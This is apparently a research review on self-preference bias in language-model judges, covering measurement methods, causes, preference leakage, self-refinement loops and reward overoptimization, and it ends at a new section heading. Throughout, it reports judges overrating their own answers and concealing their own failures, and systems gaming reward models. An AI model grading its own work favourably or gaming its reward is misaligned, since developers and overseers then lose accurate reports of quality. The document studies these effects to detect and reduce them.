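Suppose a judge's own answers are better than its competitor's on 80% of questions. It chooses its own answer 95% of the time when that answer is better (LSP) and 60% of the time when it is worse (ILSP). Its self-win rate is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 88%, compared with the 80% it deserves. The bias is therefore 8 points, because the judge gains 12 points by choosing its own worse answers and loses 4 by rejecting its own better ones. If LSP were 85%, the gain and loss would cancel and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still choose its own answer on 60% of the questions where it was worse. For this reason, most studies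 look at ILSP separately.

When the score is a win rate, this bias is the judge's average error, B, from the first section. But the formula alone can't show that authorship causes the error. A judge that votes at random has an ILSP of 50%, but it would also vote for anyone else's bad answers 50% of the time. To show self-preference, an experimenter also has to measure how the judge treats comparable answers by others.

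### Tasks with known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured quality using tasks whose answers can be checked for correctness: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks with unit tests (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents, with each pair shown in both orders. To separate deserved from undeserved votes, Chen and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

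Models that did better on a task chose their own answers more often, but they were also more accurate judges. The correlation between a model's accuracy on the task and its accuracy as a judge ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. When the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer on MATH500, it was the correct one about 97% of the time for Qwen and 95% for Llama. On the other two tasks, it was the correct one 81% to 89% of the time.

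The same models judged badly when their own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of these cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. These figures are compatible with the previous ones because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 questions and chooses its own answer on all 95. If it also chooses its own answer on four of the other five, 95 of those 99 choices are still correct. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but, when they were wrong, tended to choose their own answer more often.

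### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

The 86% has an innocent explanation. Qwen2.5-72B got these questions wrong, so it may not know enough to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues tested this directly. For each question on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, they found another model whose answer also lost to that reference. They then gave the judge this substitute and the reference to compare. The surplus is

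surplus = probability of a vote for the judge's own losing answer − probability of a vote for the substitute

If the question merely confuses the judge, the two probabilities should be about equal. Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to the set-ups of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answer | Surplus over substitutes, in points |
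|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ | 25.8% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

(The third column averages the probability of a vote, while Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, so the percentages differ.)

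For most judges on MATH500, the surplus was close to zero or negative. Across all the set-ups, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, leaving 10.4% above the baseline. About half of the original findings remained statistically significant. A lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* says that self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. This stronger claim is hard to reconcile with half of the findings remaining significant.

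The average also hides large differences between judges. The mean reduction on MATH500 was 99%, but some judges had a negative surplus, and so a reduction of more than 100%, which offset the 20-point surplus that Qwen2.5-72B kept. Judges also ranked differently by surplus than by raw rate. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had the highest surplus of the eleven judges but one of the lowest raw rates, so a developer choosing by raw rate would have ranked it among the best.

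The substitutes may have been worse than the judge's own answers, or wrong in a different way. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then using only models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent but noisier. Sample size is a bigger problem for individual judges. The 20-point surplus on MATH500 comes from only 20 questions, because Qwen2.5-72B rarely lost. On summaries, translation and general instructions, other models also decided which answer was better, so their errors could affect the surplus.

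If the sceptical reading is right, a judge's errors on hard questions still inflate scores, but they do so for every model that makes the same mistakes. A comparison between the judge's model and a rival would then be fair, even though both scores would be too high. The remaining 10.4% could still favour one side.

### Answers of equal quality

On open-ended tasks, there is no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not compete, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The measure is

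β = share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share in which it picks a designated answer both times when neither answer is its own

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. At one extreme, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4% (β = +0.31). At the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2% (β = −0.23).

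A score near zero can also come from a judge that can't tell good answers from bad. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each judge on pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Llama 3.2-3B had a β of almost zero, but it identified the better answer only 51% of the time. Thirteen of the 20 judges got at least 80% of these pairs right. Of those, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were roughly neutral, so accurate judges were not always neutral. Bias also differed between models from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3-0324 had a β of 0.02, while its successor DeepSeek-V3.2 had a β of 0.23. A developer who upgrades a judge should therefore measure its bias again.

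Subtracting the baseline may not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. When neither answer is the judge's own, the designated one is about as likely to be the shorter as the longer, so a preference for length averages out of the baseline. It doesn't average out of the first term if the judge's own model usually writes long answers. Some of β may therefore be length bias or a preference for markdown. Two models also classified the pairs as equal or unequal, and they agreed with human experts 79.8% of the time in a check on 1,000 answers chosen to include many close calls.

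### Yes-or-no criteria

Splitting quality into precise criteria might be expected to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models, each of which judged its own outputs and those of the other 11. They began with the judge's overestimation rate for a given model's outputs:

O(judge, model) = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all criteria that the model's outputs fail

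This is the judge's false-positive rate on that model's work. A lenient judge has a high rate for everyone, so they divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for unrelated models:

overestimation ratio = O(judge, itself) / average of O(judge, unrelated models)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A ratio above 1 means the judge overlooks its own failures more often than other models' failures, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

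One experiment used 5,685 unit tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as criteria. The judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test, and a computer could check every verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
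| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge but also had by far the highest ratio. This is possible because the ratio ignores every test that a program really passed. GPT-5's programs failed only 337 tests, and it marked 128 of those as passed. These errors are about 2% of all the tests on its own programs, so they barely affect its accuracy. The ratio is also large because GPT-5 very rarely marked unrelated models' failures as passed. Gemma 3 12B missed a larger share of its own failures than GPT-5 did, but it missed other models' failures about as often, so its ratio was close to 1 even though it is a bad judge of code.

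The sceptical argument also applies here, because a strong programmer's remaining mistakes are subtle and GPT-5's failures may therefore be harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues checked this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model failed. GPT-5's ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests and the uncertainty is wide, but the lower end of every range was above 3. On this evidence, difficulty explains much of the ratio of 20, but not all of it.

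Results on other objective criteria were much weaker. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows simple instructions such as not using commas, ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it had failed only 32 instructions, too few to be confident that it was biased.

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations described earlier, has more subjective criteria and no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54. Several judges had ratios below 1, including the two Llama models, at 0.71 and 0.80, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.90. Some of these figures depend on the comparison group. When the researchers compared Claude Haiku only with models whose answers were of similar quality, its ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13. The choice of reference can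 also change the ratio. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five reference models, had a ratio of 1.00, which rose to 1.26 when OpenAI's models were excluded from the reference.

To measure the effect on final scores, they also subtracted the reference score for each model from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference across all models to allow for general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The second figure probably overstates self-preference. Three other judges that often disagreed with the reference (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 30B) also gave Gemma 3 4B between 3 and 5 extra points, which suggests that part of its bonus comes from poor judging.

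### One answer, eight judges

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues uses newer models and holds the answer itself constant. The eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising American physicians had asked about real cases. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer,

rank bias = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the answer's own model

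A positive rank bias means that the judge ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. Because every judge ranks the same answer, writing well does not by itself produce a positive rank bias. With eight answers and no ties, the average place a judge gives its own answer is 1 + 7 × (1 − win rate). Adding the rank bias gives the average place from the other judges.

| Judge | Own win rate | Own answer's average place, own ranking | Average place, other judges | Rank bias |
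|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 |

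All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers close to first, while the other judges ranked them in the lower half.

Random errors cannot produce this pattern. A judge that ranked its own answers at random would place them at rank 4.5 on average, the middle of the ranking. That would move Claude Opus 5's answers down from second place, but Opus moved them up.

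A judge can also be consistently wrong. If a model tends to treat a certain drug as the best treatment, it will probably recommend that drug as a doctor and reward the recommendation as a judge. It would also reward any other model's answer that recommended the drug. Roytburg and colleagues' substitutes control for this possibility, but this design does not. The judge could also be right and the other seven wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not completed a review by physicians, so the study shows how far judges disagree about their own answers, but not which is correct.

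As well as ranking the answers, each judge scored them from 0 to 5 on criteria such as accuracy and completeness. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competitors but scored them 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, probably because it scores every model harshly. A developer who looked only at its scores, and not the ranks, would conclude that it was biased against itself.

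The study also covered 200 simulated consultations, in which each model played a doctor talking to a patient. The average rank bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly change as the judges saw more of the conversation. Longer answers generally ranked higher in both tasks, but length does not consistently explain the rank bias. Judges showed less self-preference on their longer answers to the physicians' questions and more on their longer consultations.

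### Attempts to reduce it

The main medical test already used the simplest safeguard, hiding which model wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names on 200 questions, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Judges therefore don't need a label to favour their own work. They may recognise it or simply find its style familiar, and the next section examines both possibilities. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, with a rank bias of 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions.

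On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than when judges scored a single answer or checked it against criteria. They suggest that seeing two answers side by side helps a judge identify its own. They tested this only on nine open models, so the result may not hold for GPT-5 or Claude.

Splitting the verdict by criterion may help developers who need pairwise comparisons. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This cut β by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat-Flash-Chat's β fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less on average.

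Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and less often still when they were models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their substitute answers and found no consistent benefit, and self-preference rose in several Qwen models. Extra reasoning can also make a judge more accurate overall without making it fairer to its competitors. When Pombal and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its overestimation ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6.

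A panel of judges from different developers reduces the effect of each member's favouritism. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five models from five families. On LiveCodeBench, this lowered the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval, the improvements were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its remaining ratio of about 4 on LiveCodeBench must come largely from other judges that also missed its mistakes. This supports the view that its mistakes are hard to spot, and it shows that a panel cannot correct an error that most of its members share.

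### How large a lead can self-preference overturn?

The answer depends on the judge, the task and the format. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's 128 false passes would add about 2.3 points to its own pass rate, while its errors on a typical rival's failures would add only a few tenths of a point to the rival's. GPT-5's true pass rate was 4 points ahead of the next model's, so the net gain of about 2 points would have exaggerated its lead but not created it. A ratio of 20 sounds much more serious because it does not reflect how many failures there were to overlook.

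On HealthBench, GPT-5 was 8 points ahead of the next model on the reference score, so its bonus of 4.6 points did not decide first place. But the next five models spanned only 6 points, so the same bonus would have lifted the sixth-placed model to third.

The medical rankings were just as close in the middle. Five of the eight models had average places between 3.37 and 4.62, a range of 1.25, close to the average rank bias of 1.22. Any one of them could therefore gain several positions if it were the only judge. Claude Opus 5 led the second-placed model by 1.48 places, which is more than the average bias but less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pairwise contests are the most vulnerable to this bias. If LongCat-Flash-Chat judged its own answers against equally good ones, it would win at least 74% of the comparisons, when a fair result would be 50%.

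As a rough guide, when a judge scores its own model higher than another, a lead of less than about 5 points out of 100 is not convincing. A developer can check the lead by having an unrelated model grade the same answers. If the lead disappears, human grading or a ground-truth check can show which judge is right.

A selection loop, by contrast, often compares two versions of one system. If the judge's model writes the answers under both the old and new prompts, the self-preference bonus may cancel out like any other constant error. Self-preference inflates the gain only if the bonus grows, for example when the developer replaces another company's model with the judge's own, or when successive rewrites make the answers more like the judge's.

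## What causes self-preference, and does it extend to related models?

A judge may favour its own answers because it recognises them, because their style is familiar, or because it rates the claims in them as true. The cause determines which other models benefit. Self-recognition would raise only the scores of the judge's own model, whereas a preference for familiar text would also raise those of any model that has learned to write like the judge.

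### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether self-recognition, a model's ability to pick out its own text, leads to self-preference. They showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked which summary was better and which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task.

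Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles until the models could identify their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries, in a roughly linear relationship. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers caution that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes preference.

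*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) came closer to a causal test. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. When a judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right, recognising its own answer was strongly correlated with preferring it (r = 0.63). After two words in the judge's answer were replaced with synonyms, judges recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. The edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so poorer wording cannot explain most of the change.

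### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured this with perplexity. For a text of T tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of ln p over the tokens)

A text's perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 10 if it gives each one 1/10. A model usually has low perplexity on its own text because it tends to generate tokens to which it assigns high probability.

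Wataoka and colleagues compared model judges' choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to a competitor's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the competitor's, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges tested. OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate GPT-4's perplexity, so the researchers used six open models to test whether perplexity could explain the preference. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and equally strongly whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

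Perplexity does not fully explain judges' preferences. Pombal and colleagues found that even among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, judges overlooked their own failures 1.48 times as often as other models' failures on programming tasks, though only 1.03 times as often on medical conversations. On the programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which had judges compare answers in different languages, found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so differences in perplexity account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

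### Shared style and shared beliefs

If style matters, putting two models' answers in the same style should reduce the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three other models gives those answers. After they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competitors' answers in the same style, Llama 3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Llama 3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker answers, which would lower the measured bias without making the judge fairer.

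Post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, also affects self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, and the resulting models had biases of 2.1 and 1.1 points. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained on different data had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points. Models trained on the same examples probably write and judge more alike.

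Self-preference rose when Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. They had expected that removing all differences in style would reduce it further. With style equal, the judge could still favour the answer whose conclusion it shared. To compare the two influences, they attached an explanation written by the judge to the competitor's correct choice, and the competitor's explanation to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the competitor's choice, so their own style could outweigh their earlier conclusion. Shared belief is harder to remove than style, because a judge has to rely on what it believes to decide whether an answer is correct.

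### Author labels

A label alone can create the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Because all the sentences came from the same list, no selection reflected the writing style of the model that chose it.

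Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage disappeared after Chae and colleagues adjusted for selection quality and judge severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They then labelled some selections "your own selection" and others as the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, whoever had made the selection. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction.

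The effect was smaller on research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility. In the medical study described earlier, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. Names may work differently from the words "your own", because they carry reputations and a judge may not recognise a name as its own.

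Chae and colleagues take the result without labels as evidence against the familiarity explanation. However, perplexity depends heavily on wording, which was identical here, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary prose. Judging from all these experiments, style, belief and labels most likely each contribute, in proportions that vary with the judge and the task.

### Preference leakage

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on a stronger model's outputs. If the stronger model later acts as the judge, it may favour the student, whose style it partly shares. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and studied three cases: the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, one was trained from the other or on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

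In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li, Sun and colleagues trained separate copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the students compete in pairs. The two models that had taught a pair also judged it. For each student,

excess = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

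The leakage score is the average of the two students' excesses. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives that student 40%, each student's average win rate is 50%. Since 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With a Qwen student, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. All the large scores involve Gemini, and the measure doesn't distinguish bias in one judge from bias in both. If GPT-4o rated the two students equally and Gemini gave its own student a 70% win rate, the score would still be about 21%. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama may mean that neither favours its own student, or they may mean that the two judges have similar preferences.

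Li, Sun and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, with Mistral students, to compare the relationships:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer is a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older judge | 2.8% |

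In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers generated the training data for a new Mistral model. The new model was not trained on the judge's own text, but the judge's bias towards it was almost as large as towards a model that was.

The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO. Training on a judge's text therefore seems to transfer more of its preferences than training on its verdicts, at least for this pair of models. Mixing in other data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, but there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

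The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, with accuracies of 30% to 53%. The answers did have distinctive features, because a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. These results suggest that familiarity explains leakage better than recognition does. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting answers to remove their distinctive style reduced the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%.

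### When a model trains on its own verdicts

The bias can grow if a model writes answers, grades them and then revises or learns from those it scored highly. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) studied this in self-refinement, where a model criticises its draft, rewrites it and keeps the new version only if it gives that version a higher score. The study ran ten rounds on tasks including translation, where an answer lost one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to a minimum of −25.

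A graduate student checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first round of revision and after the tenth. GPT-4 initially scored its own translations 8.1 points too high on average, and by the end 14.6 points too high. Gemini's overestimate rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The human scores showed no measurable improvement for any of the three. In one example, the original sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that healthy rats had developed diabetes, and its two revisions kept this mistake. The human score began and ended at −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

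The translations became more fluent, according to an automatic measure. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased another system's translations in their own style, they also overrated the paraphrases more than the originals, mainly because their scores did not reflect the drop in quality.

Self-preference may not explain all of the growing overestimate. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest also accumulates ordinary grading errors, and Xu and colleagues did not run another model's translations through the same loop for comparison. The same problem affects their test of self-rewarding training, in which a model learns from the answers it scores highest. When Llama 2-7B chose the best of 32 of its own translations instead of producing one, its overestimate rose from 8.8 to 20.9 points. Even a judge without self-preference would show some increase because of the winner's curse.

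*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of this training in which familiarity is the explicit goal. The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is its log-probability under the current model:

reward = log P(y | x)

For answers of equal length, a higher reward means lower perplexity. Suppose there are two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each round of training squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. The first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Accuracy improves if that answer is correct, but if it is wrong, the model only becomes more confident in its mistake.

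More recent work partly supports the concern. Zhou (2026) used Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, and three of five training runs raised the judge's pass rate by 16 to 21 points without a significant change in accuracy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and that human preference data is still necessary. Another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), says that self-rewarding training amplifies self-preference, but it cites Xu and colleagues for this, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

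Other results suggest that the drift has limits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) argues that repeating a round of fine-tuning mostly changes little. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly refines its own answer, the edits shrink roughly exponentially and the answer soon stops changing much. If each edit is half the size of the one before, the edits can never add up to more than twice the first. But an answer can stop changing while it is still wrong. GPT-4 had given its mistranslation a perfect score, so no later version could have replaced it.

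*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared self-refinement in small models with using the same number of tokens to generate more answers. Methods in which the model assessed its own output did worse in all twelve comparisons, though not always significantly, and individual methods could still have modest benefits.

### Hiding and rewriting

Removing author labels takes almost no effort and prevents the effect that Chae and colleagues measured. This is especially relevant to self-refinement, where the prompt may tell the model that it is grading its own draft. But removing labels does not prevent self-preference that comes from style or shared beliefs.

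Paraphrasing has had mixed results. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, small synonym changes reduced the bias, but having the judge rewrite its competitor's answer increased it. Li, Sun and colleagues tried several remedies with GPT-4 judging models trained on data from its own family. Using human verdicts as the reference, they took the share of these models' losses that GPT-4 turned into wins, minus the share of their wins that it denied them. The result was 17.8 points originally and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it to 15.6. The best method, which adjusted the judge's scores using a held-out set, reduced it to 7.3.

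### Why another brand of judge may not be independent

A judge from another company does not grade its own answers, but it may have learned from the same text as the model it grades. In Li, Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini favoured Mistral models that had learned from their answers at second hand. This bias was about seven times as large as an older GPT judge's bias towards GPT-4o's students, measured together with the equivalent Gemini pair. The source of a model's training data can therefore matter more than its brand, but most developers do not disclose that source.

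Shared preference data can have a similar effect. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour the style of certain model families. They note that these families supply much of the text in widely used public preference datasets, so other reward models trained on the same data are likely to develop the same bias. They do not expect a simple correction like the one for length to work, because style is too closely tied to content.

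Shared components may also lead judges to favour related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models score one another's image captions and adjusted for each judge's scoring habits and each model's caption quality. All 12 favoured their own captions, and some also favoured those of related models. The researchers suggest that reused components and overlapping training data explain the family preferences, but they did not test this by changing either one. Models with no obvious family connection can also make the same mistakes. For example, a Qwen judge accepted many of the wrong answers that Zhou's Gemma model had learned to produce.

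### Moving judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct judges without any human labels. Their method modifies Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a model's rating after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the update. A small neural network adjusts K for each comparison and replaces the result with a value between 0 and 1. One of its inputs is how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt. The network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

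On 100 new prompts, this raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the inputs based on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

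The simple average of the ten uncorrected judges did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run all ten judges may as well average them. The correction is more useful for someone who can run only one judge after training the network.

As with the panel in the previous section, neither approach can remove a shared error. In their theoretical analysis, Zhang, Wang and colleagues use a simplified model:

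new error = α × old error + (1 − α) × average error

Suppose three judges overrate a candidate by 17, 3 and 7 points, partly because they all like long answers. The average error is 9 points. With α at 0.5, the errors become 13, 6 and 8 points. The judges now agree more closely, but the average error is still 9 points and the most accurate judge's error has risen from 3 to 6.

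## What happens when a system is optimised to satisfy a judge?

A judge's preferences for length, markdown or familiar text exist before anyone optimises against it. Optimisation can also lead the candidate to make kinds of mistakes that were rare when the developer chose the judge, and the judge may accept them.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers first measured this effect with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track a language model's true quality as they optimised it, but human ratings of every version would have cost too much. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised against one proxy at a time, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score.

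As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-n selection and one for reinforcement learning:

gold score, best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold score, reinforcement learning = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is how far optimisation has moved the system from its starting point, where the gold score is set to 0. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new systems, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

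Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = α/(2β), or 1.67, which means choosing the best of about 43 answers and gives a gold score of 0.83. Choosing from 1,000 answers lowers the gold score to 0.66, and from 60,000 to 0.16, even though the winner's proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

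Noise alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of every gain is real, so quality still rises. A falling gold score means the proxy is systematically wrong about the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to errors of this kind, and β was smaller for larger proxies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for model judges. It treats the judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the average bias.

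The formulas have held up reasonably well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. But a developer can't use the formulas alone to decide when to stop, because α and β have to be estimated from gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work did not establish how far a developer can optimise with a given amount of preference data. The gold score in these experiments also came from another model, which could share the proxy's mistakes.

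### Training a model to pass its own grading

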